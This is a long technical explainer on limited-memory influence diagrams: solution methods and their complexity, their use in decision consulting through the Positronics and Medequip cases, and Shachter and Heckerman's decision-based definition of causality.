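A breeder with perfect records can expect 729, so forgetting costs him only two kroner per pig. His best strategy is never to inject in the first month, to inject in the second if both tests so far were positive, and to inject in the third if the second or third test was positive. The paper instead says to inject in the third month if the third test is positive or the first two both were. With the paper's numbers, that rule yields 726, less than the forgetful breeder gets. The two rules differ for a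 pig that tests negative, then positive, then negative. This pig has had no injection, and its probability of disease is 0.32, well above 1/7.

Each update never lowers expected utility, and there are finitely many deterministic strategies, so the method must stop. For a Markov decision process with no final stage, if the method starts from the same policy at every stage, one cycle amounts to one step of policy iteration, which Ronald Howard published in 1960.

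### Where the method gets stuck

When single policy updating stops, no change to one policy alone can improve the strategy, but changing two at once might. Suppose two colleagues in separate rooms each choose A or B. They receive 10 if both choose A, 6 if both choose B, and 0 otherwise. If they start with both choosing B, either of them would lower the payoff to 0 by switching alone. The method therefore stops at 6, although the best strategy gives 10.

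Starting with random choices solves this problem. If the second colleague picks A half the time, the first expects 5 from A and 3 from B, so she switches to A and the second follows. Any starting probability of A above 0.375 leads to the same result.

A random start can also fail. Suppose the first colleague sees a fair coin land and raises one of two flags. The second sees only the flag and guesses the coin, and they receive 10 for a correct guess. The best strategy is to use one flag for heads and the other for tails, which earns 10 every time. But if the first colleague starts by raising flags at random, the flag carries no information about the coin, and all four of the second colleague's policies earn 5 on average. If the method breaks the tie by choosing "always guess heads", the flag no longer affects the guess. Neither colleague can then improve the result alone, so the method stops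 at 5.

### Which observations matter

Some information arcs do not affect the best strategy, and an analyst can identify many of them from the graph alone. An arc from a variable X to a decision D is nonrequisite if D and its other parents d-separate X from every utility node downstream of D. Otherwise X is a requisite observation for D. Whatever the policies for the other decisions, some best policy for D ignores its nonrequisite parents, so the analyst can delete the arcs from those parents without lowering the maximum expected utility.

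Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon (2011), in *Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams*, illustrate this with a game. Participants take turns adding a ball to an urn or removing one. The urn holds at most two balls, so adding to a full urn has no effect, and anyone who tries to remove a ball from an empty urn has to put two in. The group wins if the urn is empty at the end. If every participant sees the urn and learns what the previous participant did, the previous choice is nonrequisite, because the state of the urn already contains all the relevant information about the past.

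Lauritzen and Nilsson prove that deleting nonrequisite arcs until none remain produces the same graph in any order, because deleting one never makes another arc requisite. This graph is the unique minimal reduction. Deleting an arc can make a requisite arc nonrequisite, so a program may have to go through the decisions more than once.

### When one cycle is enough

For some graphs, single policy updating is also guaranteed to find the best strategy. A decision is extremal if it and its parents d-separate the utility nodes downstream of it from all other decisions and their parents. An extremal decision has a policy that is best whatever the other decision makers do, so the solver needs to optimize that policy only once.

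In an ordinary influence diagram the last decision is extremal, because the decision maker knows the earlier decisions and the information behind them. The forgetful breeder's third decision is not extremal, because the probability of disease depends on his earlier policy. After a negative test, it is 0.12 if he has never injected and 0.04 if he has always injected. Both are below 1/7, the threshold for injecting, so the best policy is the same. But if an injection cost 91 kroner, the threshold would fall to 0.10, and after a negative test he should inject if he had never injected before but not if he always had.

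After finding the policy for an extremal decision, the solver turns the decision into a chance node that follows that policy. This may make another decision extremal. If the process can continue until no decisions are left, the diagram is soluble. Single policy updating then finds an optimal strategy in one cycle if it starts from random policies and updates the decisions in this order. Every ordinary influence diagram is soluble, so the method also solves the classical problems.

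The random start is necessary because a fixed policy can make some information states impossible. Any choice in those states then counts as best, including one that would be bad under other policies. Lauritzen and Nilsson point out that Zhang, Qi and Poole overlooked this in their 1994 paper, which makes two of its results inaccurate. Lauritzen and Nilsson also describe Zhang's condition, stepwise-decomposability, as slightly narrower than solubility.

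Solubility is sufficient but not necessary for the method to find the best strategy. The forgetful breeder's diagram is not soluble, yet the method found his best strategy. Even without checking all 64 strategies, he could bound how far his strategy is from the best. Suppose that each month he remembered whether he had injected the pig the month before, and someone told him whether it had really been ill then. Adding arcs for this information makes the diagram soluble, and its best strategy gives 732. This is an upper bound for the original problem, so a breeder who has found a strategy worth 727 can gain at most 5.

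### How hard LIMIDs are

Calculating the expected utility of a given strategy is no harder than calculating probabilities in a Bayesian network. Finding the best strategy is difficult because there can be so many of them. A single decision with ten options and four three-valued parents has 10^81 policies.

Less information can make a problem harder to solve, even though it makes the policies smaller. In the urn game, if each participant sees the urn, the diagram is soluble and the last decision can be settled first. If nobody sees anything, the group needs a fixed plan, and the best action for one participant depends on what all the others will do. Suppose the urn starts with zero, one or two balls with equal probability. The chance of winning with the best strategy is:

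| Participants | Nobody sees the urn | Everyone sees the urn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Three | 2/3 | 1 |
| Four | 1 | 1 |

With four participants, "add, add, remove, remove" always works, because the first two additions fill the urn whatever it held at the start. Finding this plan requires considering all four choices together.

Mauá and colleagues prove that with other tables in place of the urn's rules, this kind of problem is NP-complete. Their result holds when no variable has more than three values, the treewidth is two, and the graph has no loops, even ignoring the direction of the arrows. The proof starts from the partition problem, which asks whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon note in *The Complexity of Approximately Solving Influence Diagrams* (2012) that the problem stays hard with a single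 utility node and decisions that have no parents. With no-forgetting, a graph of bounded treewidth would be easy to solve.

Even finding an approximately optimal strategy is hard if variables can have any number of values. Let θ be the number of probabilities and utilities that specify the diagram. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm, including fast methods such as single policy updating, can guarantee a strategy within any fixed factor smaller than 2^θ of the best. The theorem concerns the worst case, so a method without a guarantee may still do well, as in the pig example.

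If the treewidth and the number of values per variable are both bounded, there is a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme for finding the best strategy. For any ε above zero, an algorithm can find a strategy whose expected utility is at least the maximum divided by 1 + ε, in time polynomial in the size of the diagram and in 1/ε. The guarantee applies to utilities rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

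### Keeping several candidates

The algorithm behind that scheme is a form of variable elimination that keeps sets of tables instead of single tables. Each table in a set corresponds to a different combination of policies for the decisions processed so far.

In the example of the two colleagues who want to match, eliminating the first colleague's decision leaves two tables over the second's choice. If the first picks A, the payoffs are 10 for A and 0 for B. If she picks B, they are 0 and 6. Neither table is at least as good as the other in every entry, so the algorithm keeps both and finds the payoff of 10 when it processes the second decision. Single policy updating has to commit to one of them. If the first colleague also had an option C that paid 4 when the second chose A and 0 when he chose B, its table would be no better than A's in any entry. The algorithm would discard it, along with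 every strategy that contains C.

The approximate version also drops a table if another table's entries match its own to within a small factor. For a diagram with m variables, a factor of 1 + ε/(2m) keeps the accumulated loss within the guaranteed factor of 1 + ε.

Mauá and colleagues tested the exact version on 1,620 random LIMIDs against an earlier method by de Campos and Ji, which turns the problem into a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each method had 12 hours per diagram. Variable elimination solved about 96% of the diagrams and the earlier method about 68%. The largest problem that each solved had 10^64 and 10^25 strategies, respectively. Some of the average times over the solved diagrams were:

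| Decisions | Chance nodes | Earlier method | Variable elimination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 28 | 1,175 s (96% solved) | 0.05 s (all solved) |
| 20 | 58 | 11,895 s (11% solved) | 2 s (all solved) |
| 50 | 48 | 5,014 s (10% solved) | 0.5 s (all solved) |

Discarding inferior tables makes the method practical. No set grew beyond about a million tables, even in problems with 10^64 strategies. The number of variables mattered less than the size of the individual policies. Neither method solved any diagram in the groups that allowed up to 64 combinations of a decision's options and its parents' values.

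With ε = 0.1, the approximation scheme was slower on average than the exact algorithm in almost every group of diagrams, because comparing tables took more time than it saved. The scheme solved six diagrams that the exact algorithm could not finish, but failed on two that the exact algorithm solved.

### Searching through histories

Khaled, Hansen and Yuan (2013), in *Solving Limited-Memory Influence Diagrams Using Branch-and-Bound Search*, adapt decision-tree search to decision makers who forget. If two histories leave the decision maker with the same remembered information, their branches meet at one node, so the search explores what follows only once and the tree becomes a much smaller graph. They get upper bounds as Lauritzen and Nilsson did in their pig example, from a version of the diagram in which the decision maker knows more than she really does.

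They tried it on a robot that moves through a maze and remembers its past moves but not its past sensor readings. They also tried it on a game in which two agents stand before two doors, with a tiger behind one and treasure behind the other. Each agent can listen or open a door, and neither knows what the other hears or does.

| Problem | Stages | Decisions | Chance nodes | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
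| Maze | 5 | 5 | 32 | 4 s |
| Maze | 10 | 10 | 62 | 50 min |
| Tiger | 4 | 8 | 12 | 0.5 s |
| Tiger | 8 | 16 | 24 | 53 min |

The ten-stage maze has 10^156 strategies. Each extra stage multiplies the solution time by almost four, so a few more would make the maze infeasible to solve. Random LIMIDs with 10 to 20 decisions took between 4 seconds and 16 minutes, though the published selection leaves out diagrams whose bounds would have required a lot of computation.

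The proof that this search finds the best strategy seems to have a gap, because it assumes that two histories with the same remembered information lead to identical subproblems. In the flag example, both coin results can lead to the same flag, and the search would merge them. But the probability of heads at the merged node depends on which flag rule the first colleague follows. If the search values that node as though the flag had been raised at random, it finds 5 instead of 10. The same could happen in the maze, where a remembered move is evidence about the forgotten reading that prompted it. The times therefore measure how fast the search runs, but the strategies it finds may not be the best.

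Limiting memory did not make the maze problem easy to solve. Hansen, Shi and Khaled's 2016 algorithm solved a ten-move maze with perfect memory in less than a minute, though the comparison is rough because the machines and implementations differ. Perfect memory may help because a decision maker who remembers everything can summarise the past in a belief about where the robot is.

### Integer programming

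Another approach is to write the whole problem as a mixed-integer program and give it to a commercial solver. The program uses 0-or-1 variables to record which option each policy picks. The solver first lets these variables take fractional values, which gives an upper bound on expected utility, and then searches for whole-number solutions until the best strategy found reaches the bound. If it runs out of time, it can still report the gap between them.

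Decision Programming, a method developed by Ahti Salo, Juho Andelmin and Fabricio Oliveira, has a variable for every path, which is one combination of values of all the chance and decision variables. Linear constraints make this variable equal to the probability of the path's chance events if the strategy picks the path's choices, and to 0 otherwise. Expected utility is the sum of these variables, each multiplied by the utility of its path. A limit on the probability of a heavy loss can be added as another linear constraint, whereas methods based on folding back cannot easily handle such a limit. The drawback is the number of paths. The pig problem has 1,024, and each extra month multiplies that by eight, so twelve months of tests and injections would give 137 billion.

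*Integer programming on the junction tree polytope for influence diagrams* (2019) formulates an integer program that avoids listing paths. The program's variables are the joint probabilities within the clusters of a rooted junction tree, a special kind of junction tree that the paper introduces for this purpose. The size of the program therefore depends on the largest cluster. One group of test problems has about 10^48 strategies, as many as there would be for twenty decisions that each have four options and follow a four-valued observation. Four versions of the program took between 57 and 299 seconds on these problems. The fastest also had the tightest initial bound, with a gap of 0.90 between the bound and the value of the best strategy, compared with 5.18 for the slowest.

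All four versions left a gap of between 0.20 and 0.35 on that group. On a group with 10^69 strategies, one version took 498 seconds and left a gap of 0.46. By the same measure, single policy updating, the quick method, left a gap of only 0.02 on the smaller problems and 0.13 on the larger ones. In these tests the integer program was useful mainly for its bound, which showed that the strategies from single policy updating were already close to the best.

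## Influence diagrams in decision consulting

Consultants often draw an influence diagram without solving it directly. In *Decision Analysis for the Professional*, a textbook that owes much to Howard and Matheson, McNamee and Celona (2008) note that a diagram has all the computing power of a decision tree. However, they do the arithmetic on a tree and use the diagram to lay out a complex problem on one sheet of paper and to introduce probabilistic dependence to people unfamiliar with it.

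### Working back from the value measure

Their first example is a "semifictional" instrument maker, Positronics, which plans to offer a customer 100 instruments for $500,000. Everyone in the meeting is worried about losing the bid, and the head of production is also unsure what the instruments will cost to make. The team leader gets them to agree that they are all unsure about profit, then writes "Profit" and draws an oval around it. She asks what else they would like to know to help them predict profit. Most want to know the bid of their one rival, Anode, so she adds an oval for it with an arrow to profit. The head of production brings up production cost, which becomes a third oval. Anyone who knew both quantities could calculate the profit, so she gives the profit node a double outline.

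The team asks the same question about each new oval. It stops when another oval would not help anyone understand the problem, or when the ovals are simple enough for someone to judge their probabilities directly.

A facilitator could instead arrive with a small diagram of the main variables already drawn. This is quicker, but participants don't build their understanding along with the diagram. McNamee and Celona usually prefer to start from the value measure because a surprising amount of confusion comes from people never having agreed on what to maximise. For lawsuits and research projects, where the order of events matters most, they sometimes open with a tree. They admit that meetings almost never go as smoothly as the one at Positronics. People raise worries that turn out to be irrelevant, and the facilitator has to find the real uncertainties by listening.

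### Clear definitions, decisions and numbers

In these meetings, the team also uses Howard's clairvoyant, who sets the upper limit on what information is worth, to test whether each variable is clearly defined. The team imagines asking the clairvoyant for the variable's value. If the clairvoyant would have to ask a question first, the definition isn't clear enough. "Production costs in 2010" fails this test because the answer depends on whether costs are in today's dollars and whether they include depreciation. Positronics settled on a measure that left out depreciation, allocated costs and truly fixed costs. Without such a definition, two experts may give different numbers because they are estimating different things.

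The facilitator also has to separate what the client chooses from what the client only predicts. McNamee and Celona sort decisions into three levels. Policy decisions are already settled, strategic decisions are the subject of the analysis, and tactical decisions can wait. Only strategic decisions go into the diagram. A term such as "selling price" can refer to either a decision or an uncertainty. A company chooses a *target* selling price when it designs a product, but the *actual* price several years later depends on the market.

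Numerical probabilities are clearer than words. When the head of marketing at Positronics said Anode was "quite likely" to bid higher, he meant a 60 to 80% chance, but the president understood 90 to 95%. For quantities such as cost, the analyst asks for a low value that the true value has a 10% chance of falling below, a middle value, and a high value that it has a 10% chance of exceeding. As a first approximation, she assigns these values probabilities of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25.

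### The Diagnostics case

McNamee and Celona's longest example is fictitious. A company called Medequip has just bought a division, Diagnostics, whose two devices, DiagStatic and DiagRF, are losing market share. The division's head, Laura, has two weeks to prepare a budget request and can afford to develop at most one new product. With a facilitator and four colleagues from engineering, manufacturing and sales, she settles on three alternatives: sell the existing products for as long as possible, upgrade DiagRF, or design a new DiagStatic.

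The team chose net present value (NPV), the value today of future cash flows, as the value node. When asked what they would most like to know, they said market share. When asked what would help them predict it, they named the selling price, competition, the device's features, its launch date and market trends. The features were not uncertain, because the choice of strategy would determine them. The team then named market size, development cost, production cost and the technical success of the new DiagStatic.

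The first diagram had 18 nodes and the final one had nine. The team dropped extra sales of other Medequip equipment because they were too small to matter. It also dropped competition, which had helped the team think about market share but did not need to be a separate variable in the spreadsheet model that calculated NPV.

The facilitator then ran a sensitivity analysis by moving one variable at a time from its low value to its high value, keeping the others at their middle values, and recording the change in NPV. A bar chart of these changes, with the longest bar at the top, is called a tornado chart. He squared each change and expressed it as a share of the sum of the squares, because the variances of independent variables add up and each change is roughly proportional to a standard deviation. For the new DiagStatic, peak market share accounted for 63% of this sum and technical success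 for 22%, though the second figure is less reliable because it compares success with failure instead of a low value with a high one.

Seven uncertainties went into a decision tree. The engineers put the probability of technical success at 0.90. The results, in millions of dollars, were:

| Alternative | NPV with every variable at its middle value | Expected NPV |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sell existing products | 13 | 13 |
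| Upgrade DiagRF | 24 | 23 |
| New DiagStatic | 27 | 25 |

The book's text gives 22 for the upgrade, but its charts give 23, which agrees better with its other results. The new DiagStatic has the highest expected value and the widest range, from 9 to 55. When someone called it risky, the facilitator found that it stayed the best choice unless Medequip's risk tolerance was below $3 million. He estimated the actual figure at about $1,000 million.

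He also worked out what it would be worth to learn each uncertainty before choosing, and what it would be worth to control it. The value of control is the gain from being able to set a variable at its best level. Some of the figures, again in millions, were:

| Uncertainty | Value of information | Value of control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Peak market share, new DiagStatic | 1.70 | 12.61 |
| Technical success, new DiagStatic | 1.22 | 1.60 |
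| Growth rate of selling prices | 0 | 3.39 |
| All seven together | 3.42 | 29.88 |

If the project fails, it is worth 11, because the division has spent money on development and is left with its old products. If the division knew this in advance, it would upgrade DiagRF instead and gain about 12. Failure has a probability of 0.10, so information on technical success is worth about 1.2. Information about price growth is worth nothing because no growth rate would change the choice, but control over it would be valuable because higher prices increase the NPV of the chosen product. For control of all seven variables, the text gives 55.07 and the table gives 29.88. The larger number appears to be the total NPV with control, since it exceeds the smaller by 25.19, the expected NPV without control.

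The engineers said that a few weeks of cheap work would settle most of the doubt about technical success. Based on the expected values, the upgrade would be the better choice if the probability of success were below about 0.76, while McNamee and Celona put the threshold at 0.70. The estimate of 0.90 leaves some margin in either case. At the budget meeting, the board asked for the technical work before giving final approval. It also asked Laura to look at developing products for both markets, which she had ruled out at the start. Sensitivity analysis could not have shown the value of that option because the model did not include it.

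### Who knows what

In decision consulting, the diagram also serves as a list of people to interview. According to Matheson's 2013 encyclopedia entry, *Influence Diagrams*, an experienced analyst can reasonably assess the uncertainty in a single variable, but assessing more than two jointly is almost impossible. The diagram breaks the joint distribution into pieces that each match one person's expertise.

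In another Medequip example, the purchasing department gave probabilities for the price of a raw material. Manufacturing then gave probabilities for the cost of making one unit, given each price:

| Raw material price per ounce | Unit cost $200 | Unit cost $230 | Unit cost $280 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $50 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| $95 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| $200 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

Sales and marketing gave their probabilities last, for unit revenue given unit cost. The team wondered whether a different order would change the answers, so they considered asking sales first and manufacturing second. This would have meant reversing the arrow from unit cost to unit revenue, and the usual rule for arc reversal would have added the raw material price as a parent of unit revenue. The sales staff would have had to say how revenue depended on the price of a material they never bought. Any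 order gives the same joint distribution if people's judgments are consistent, but some orders require judgments that nobody in the company is equipped to make.

The diagram also keeps detail out of sight until someone needs it. The probabilities are in tables behind the nodes, so people in a meeting can argue about whether competition affects price without looking at any numbers. For a marketing problem with two decisions and two chance variables, Lumina's diagram has a handful of nodes, while a decision tree with three branches for each variable would have 121. McNamee and Celona say that a diagram for a complex problem can grow to 50 or 60 decisions and uncertainties, which general discussion cuts to between 10 and 20 and sensitivity analysis then cuts to between 5 and 10.

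### Evidence that diagrams help

Practitioners have written enthusiastically about influence diagrams. Dennis Buede, a consultant and teacher, wrote in *Influence Diagrams: A Practitioner's Perspective* (2005) that he found them "almost as critical as a laptop computer". He used them to build models with clients, to keep track of which probability distributions he still needed, and to explain the analysis and its results. In their 2005 retrospective, Howard and Matheson call the diagrams ubiquitous. These accounts come from people who teach, sell or invented the method, and they include no comparison group. They are good evidence that experienced analysts find the diagrams useful, but weaker evidence that clients understand them.

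There is little controlled evidence on influence diagrams. *The Use of Influence Diagrams in the Design of Spreadsheet Models* (O'Donnell, 2001) describes an experiment at Monash University that tested whether planning a spreadsheet with an influence diagram improves it. Many earlier studies found serious errors in a very high percentage of spreadsheets. The results suggest that the diagrams help people understand a problem and make them less likely to leave out important variables. This supports drawing the diagram before building the model, as the Diagnostics team did. But omitted variables are only one kind of spreadsheet error, and the experiment did not compare influence diagrams with decision trees.

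No controlled study seems to have compared how well people understand influence diagrams and decision trees, so claims that diagrams are easier to read rest on experience and on the diagrams' smaller size. *An Experimental Comparison of Knowledge Engineering for Expert Systems* (1987) compared decision analysis with a rule-based expert system as ways to build a computer adviser for diagnosing and treating root disorders in apple trees. It examined the effort each method required and how each handled uncertainty, not how well people understood diagrams.

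### Asymmetric problems

Many problems are asymmetric: some choices or events make later decisions or observations unnecessary. A company that does not run a survey has no results to read, and an investor who does not buy an option never has to decide whether to exercise it. A decision tree handles this by leaving out the branches that don't apply, but an influence diagram has one node for each variable and assumes that every variable takes a value in every scenario.

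The usual workaround is to add a dummy value. Medequip considers a survey of raw material supplies before it sets its prices. If it runs the survey, the result is "abundant", "as is" or "scarce". If it does not, the result node takes the value "no results". The pricing decision then has two parents, the survey choice with two values and the result with four, so its policy table has eight rows, only four of which can occur. Larger problems have more of these impossible combinations, and the diagram does not show which they are.

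In *Structuring Conditional Relationships in Influence Diagrams*, Smith, Holtzman and Matheson (1993) observe that many analysts prefer decision trees when a problem is highly asymmetric. They keep the graph but replace the table inside a node with a small tree, called a distribution tree. For the survey result, the "no survey" branch stops immediately, while the "survey" branch splits into the three results. The tree for the pricing decision has four branches instead of the table's eight rows, and a solver can skip the impossible cases. However, because the asymmetry is represented only inside the nodes, someone looking at the graph alone cannot see that a choice removes a later question. The solver also has to combine trees of different shapes instead of plain tables.

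Other researchers show the asymmetry explicitly. One approach adds a second graph that shows the possible orders of events, so the analyst has to keep two graphs consistent. Another divides the problem into symmetric parts, arranges them in a tree and solves each with standard methods. No method is consistently better than the others. In their review, Bielza, Gómez and Shenoy treat asymmetry as one of the main modelling challenges but still describe influence diagrams as the de facto standard for representing Bayesian decision problems.

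Consultants often use the simplest hybrid, drawing the diagram for discussion and then building a tree for calculation. The tree can leave out uncertainties that do not affect a given alternative. In the Diagnostics case, for example, peak market share for the new DiagStatic matters only if the division develops it. A tree that put all seven uncertainties after each of the three alternatives would have 4,374 paths. It has 180 if each uncertainty follows only the alternatives it affects and a failed project reverts to the old products. However, the analyst has to build the tree by hand or with separate software, and change it whenever the diagram changes. To find the value of information, she must also reorder the tree to put the uncertainty before the decision.

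### Common misreadings

People new to influence diagrams often misread them as flow charts. In a flow chart, an arrow leads to the next step and the reader follows one route. Two arrows leaving a node in an influence diagram are not alternative routes. Lumina warns that an arrow need not stand for a flow of material, data or money.

Readers can also misread arrows as showing order in time. McNamee and Celona point out that a diagram could have an arrow from sales in 2005 to sales in 2003, which would mean only that the person judging 2003 sales knows what happened in 2005. Arrows into or out of a decision do imply an order, so a reader has to check the kind of node before drawing conclusions about time.

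The most persistent misreading is that every arrow stands for a cause. McNamee and Celona, like Howard, therefore prefer to say that one uncertainty "is relevant to" another. The mistake is harmless while the client uses the diagram only to organise probabilities, but it can do harm when someone asks what would happen if the company *set* a variable, as the Diagnostics team did when it calculated the value of control.

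### Software and language models

Programs for drawing and solving influence diagrams date to the 1980s. *DAVID* (posted online in 2013) describes an early Macintosh prototype that let students quickly build and solve decision models. The description calls the results "most encouraging" but gives no measurements.

Lumina's program, Analytica, is built around influence diagrams. The user draws nodes and arrows and enters a formula for each variable, and the program redraws the arrows if a formula uses a variable that was not connected. A node can stand for a whole module with its own diagram inside, so a model with hundreds or thousands of variables can be divided into small diagrams. A variable can be an array, such as sales by region and year. The program also allows loops that include a time lag, such as a marketing budget that affects revenue, which in turn affects the next budget. According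 to *Influence Diagrams*, a help page from the software company TreeAge, an influence diagram shows more clearly which factors matter and how they are related, while a decision tree shows the scenarios, probabilities and payoffs.

Horvitz noted in 2005 that decision trees remained popular alongside influence diagrams, and no survey seems to show how many analysts use either today.

Language models can now draft diagrams from text, but nobody seems to have published a test of how well they draft influence diagrams. The closest work is in software engineering. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering Diagrams* (2026) reviews studies of program structure diagrams and database structure diagrams. Researchers have used language models to derive diagrams from source code, grade diagrams against reference solutions and explain diagrams to non-experts.

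These results may not carry over to decision consulting. A diagram of a program can be checked against source code, but many of the facts behind an influence diagram exist only in the judgments of the people in the meeting. A language model could suggest variables that a team has forgotten, and O'Donnell found that diagrams reduce this kind of error. But the model would also have to decide which arrows to leave out. Each arrow it left out between two uncertain quantities would be a claim of conditional independence, which the purchasing, manufacturing and sales staff would still have to confirm.

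## Defining cause by what a decision can change

Consultants who tell clients not to read arrows as causes still have to predict what a choice will do. For a long time, decision analysts did this without causal language. Shachter and Heckerman, in *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control* (2010), recall that causality was "taboo" in the field, although choosing an action is inherently causal. In 1994 they attributed this avoidance largely to the lack of a precise definition.

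Ross Shachter, of Stanford, and David Heckerman, of Microsoft Research, proposed a definition of cause in *A Decision-Based View of Causality* (1994). They revised it the next year in *A Definition and Graphical Representation for Causality* (1995) and the longer *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* (1995). They asked what people use the idea of causation for, leaving aside the old question of what causation is. Someone who believes that x causes y expects the relation between them to hold under any decision that changes only x directly, so Shachter and Heckerman tried to define causation in terms of decisions.

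### Acts, states and consequences

They start from Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), a founding text of modern decision theory. In Savage's example, a man finds five good eggs already broken into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be bad.

| State of the sixth egg | Break it into the bowl | Break it into a saucer | Throw it away |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
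| Good | six-egg omelet | six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | five-egg omelet, a good egg wasted |
| Bad | no omelet, five good eggs wasted | five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | five-egg omelet |

The columns are acts, the rows are states of the world, and the cells are consequences. The man controls only the act. Once he has chosen, the state determines the consequence, so any uncertainty about the consequence is uncertainty about the state.

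He can check the egg, but most states of the world can't be observed. For a smoker deciding whether to quit, with cancer or no cancer as the consequence, there are four states: she gets cancer only if she continues, only if she quits, in both cases, or in neither. She can never be sure which state is true, because she can't both quit and continue.

### Unresponsive variables

A variable is unresponsive to a set of decisions if its value would be the same whichever options the decision maker chose. Write x[S, D] for the value of x when the state is S and the act is D. Then x is unresponsive if

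x[S, D1] = x[S, D2] for every possible state S and every pair of acts D1 and D2.

The condition of the sixth egg is unresponsive to the decision. The number of eggs in the omelet is responsive, because if the sixth egg is good, the omelet has six eggs when that egg goes into the bowl and five when it goes into the bin. Whether a variable is responsive is a subjective judgment, since "possible" means possible in the decision maker's opinion. In 1994 Heckerman and Shachter called the unresponsive variables the "fixed set".

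If a variable is unresponsive to a decision, it is probabilistically independent of it, but a variable can be independent of a decision and still respond to it. Suppose someone bets on the toss of a fair coin, and the person tossing it doesn't know the bet. The chance of winning is 1/2 for either bet, so winning is independent of the bet. But winning responds to the bet, because whichever way the coin lands, one bet wins and the other loses.

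### Cause relative to a set of decisions

In the main example of the 1995 papers, a physician recommends for or against a drug. The patient then takes it or doesn't, and is cured or isn't. There are four ways a patient might react to the recommendation:

- A complier takes the drug only if the physician recommends it.
- A defier takes it only if the physician recommends against it.
- An always taker takes it in either case.
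- A never taker refuses it in either case.

Listing whether the patient would take the drug and whether the patient would be cured under each of the two recommendations gives 16 states of the world. In four of them, the patient would make the same choice about the drug under either recommendation but be cured under only one. A physician who rules out these four believes that her advice can affect the cure only by changing whether the patient takes the drug.

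Heckerman and Shachter call this limited unresponsiveness: the cure is unresponsive to the recommendation in states limited by whether the patient takes the drug. In general, X is unresponsive to D in states limited by Y if, in every possible state, any two acts that give Y the same value also give X the same value:

Y[S, D1] = Y[S, D2] implies X[S, D1] = X[S, D2].

A set of variables C is a cause of x with respect to the decisions D if x is unresponsive to D in states limited by C, and no smaller part of C meets this condition. Taking the drug is therefore a cause of the cure with respect to the recommendation. Causes in this sense need not be unique, and the recommendation itself is also a cause of the cure.

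Under this definition, a variable that the decisions cannot change is never a cause. Even a gene that affects how patients react to the drug isn't a cause of anything with respect to the recommendation. Two variables can also cause each other if each fully determines the other, as with "the coin matches the bet" and "the bettor wins". The causation is no longer mutual if the person tossing the coin might cheat.

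### Where ordinary influence diagrams mislead

Heckerman and Shachter found that an ordinary influence diagram can misrepresent causes by lacking an arrow where there is a cause. If the analyst leaves the coin out of the betting problem, the probability of winning is 1/2 for either bet, so the diagram needs no arrow from the bet to winning, even though the bet is a cause of winning.

A diagram can also need an arrow between two variables that have no direct causal link. The papers give no probabilities for the drug example, so the figures here are invented. Half the patients carry a gene that affects both their behavior and their response to the drug.

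| | Takes the drug if the advice is for it | Takes it if the advice is against | Cured with the drug | Cured without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gene | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| No gene | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Among patients who take the drug, 71% recover if the physician recommended it and 64% if she advised against it. Her advice affects recovery only through whether the patient takes the drug. The rates differ because most patients who take the drug against advice lack the gene, and the drug works less well for them. Whether the patient takes the drug is a collider between the advice and the gene, so observing it makes the two dependent. An analyst who leaves the gene out of the diagram has to draw an arrow from the advice to recovery, or the diagram will wrongly imply that the two are independent given whether the patient takes the drug.

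This example also refutes the 1994 paper's claim that limited unresponsiveness implies conditional independence. The proof of one theorem in that paper relied on the claim. In 1995 Heckerman and Shachter stated that the implication fails, and they gave a factor like this gene as the reason.

### What "causal influence diagram" meant in 1994

The 1994 paper already used the term "causal influence diagram" for an influence diagram in which every chance node is unresponsive to the decisions in states limited by the node's parents. An analyst can check this condition one node at a time. Heckerman and Shachter prove that when it holds for every node, if a set of chance nodes C intersects every directed path from the decisions to x, then x is unresponsive to the decisions in states limited by C.

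This solves only the first problem. The analyst has to add the arrow from the bet to winning in the betting diagram, but can keep the extra arrow from the recommendation to the cure in the drug diagram without the gene.

The condition also does not restrict arrows between variables that no decision affects. In the earlier problem of the physician who sees a symptom and decides whether to treat, her decision affects neither the disease D nor the pathological state P, so the diagram with D → P and the one with P → D both qualify as causal influence diagrams in the 1994 sense. Heckerman and Shachter used a stricter term, "causal network", for a diagram in which the parents of every chance node are its causes, and only one of the diagrams in their paper qualified. Later writers on AI agents use "causal influence diagram" in nearly this stricter sense, with every arrow causal.

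### Mapping variables and Howard canonical form

A diagram can't directly give the value of learning something that the decision will affect, such as whether Shachter's encephalitis patient will recover. The analyst has to replace recovery with the outcome the patient would have under each option, and Ronald Howard had developed a standard form of diagram for this purpose.

The new quantity is the mapping variable x(y), which records the value x would take for each value of y. For the smoker, "cancer as a function of smoking" has the four values listed earlier, such as "cancer only if she continues". Its value and her choice together determine whether she gets cancer. Nobody can observe the mapping variable directly, but a test of how susceptible her lung tissue is to tobacco smoke would give evidence about it. She should pay no more for such a test than it would be worth to her to learn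 the mapping variable itself.

In Howard canonical form, every chance node that responds to a decision is a deterministic function of its parents, and all the uncertainty sits in nodes that no decision affects. Heckerman and Shachter build such a diagram in these steps:

1. List the unresponsive variables first.
2. For each responsive variable x, find a set of causes C among the decisions and the earlier variables. One always exists, since the decisions themselves will do.
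3. Add the mapping variable x(C), and make x a deterministic function of C and x(C).
4. Assess how the unresponsive variables, including the new ones, depend on one another.

In the drug example, this gives one mapping variable for the patient's reaction to advice and another for his reaction to the drug. The second has the values helped, hurt, always cured and never cured. An always taker gets the drug whatever the physician recommends, so her recommendation can't distinguish "helped" from "always cured" for him. Heckerman and Shachter therefore require an extra decision that sets whether the patient gets the drug, such as secretly injecting it, which works only if there is no placebo effect. Howard's version avoided this problem by allowing only decisions as arguments of a mapping variable, which makes it less general than the 1995 form.

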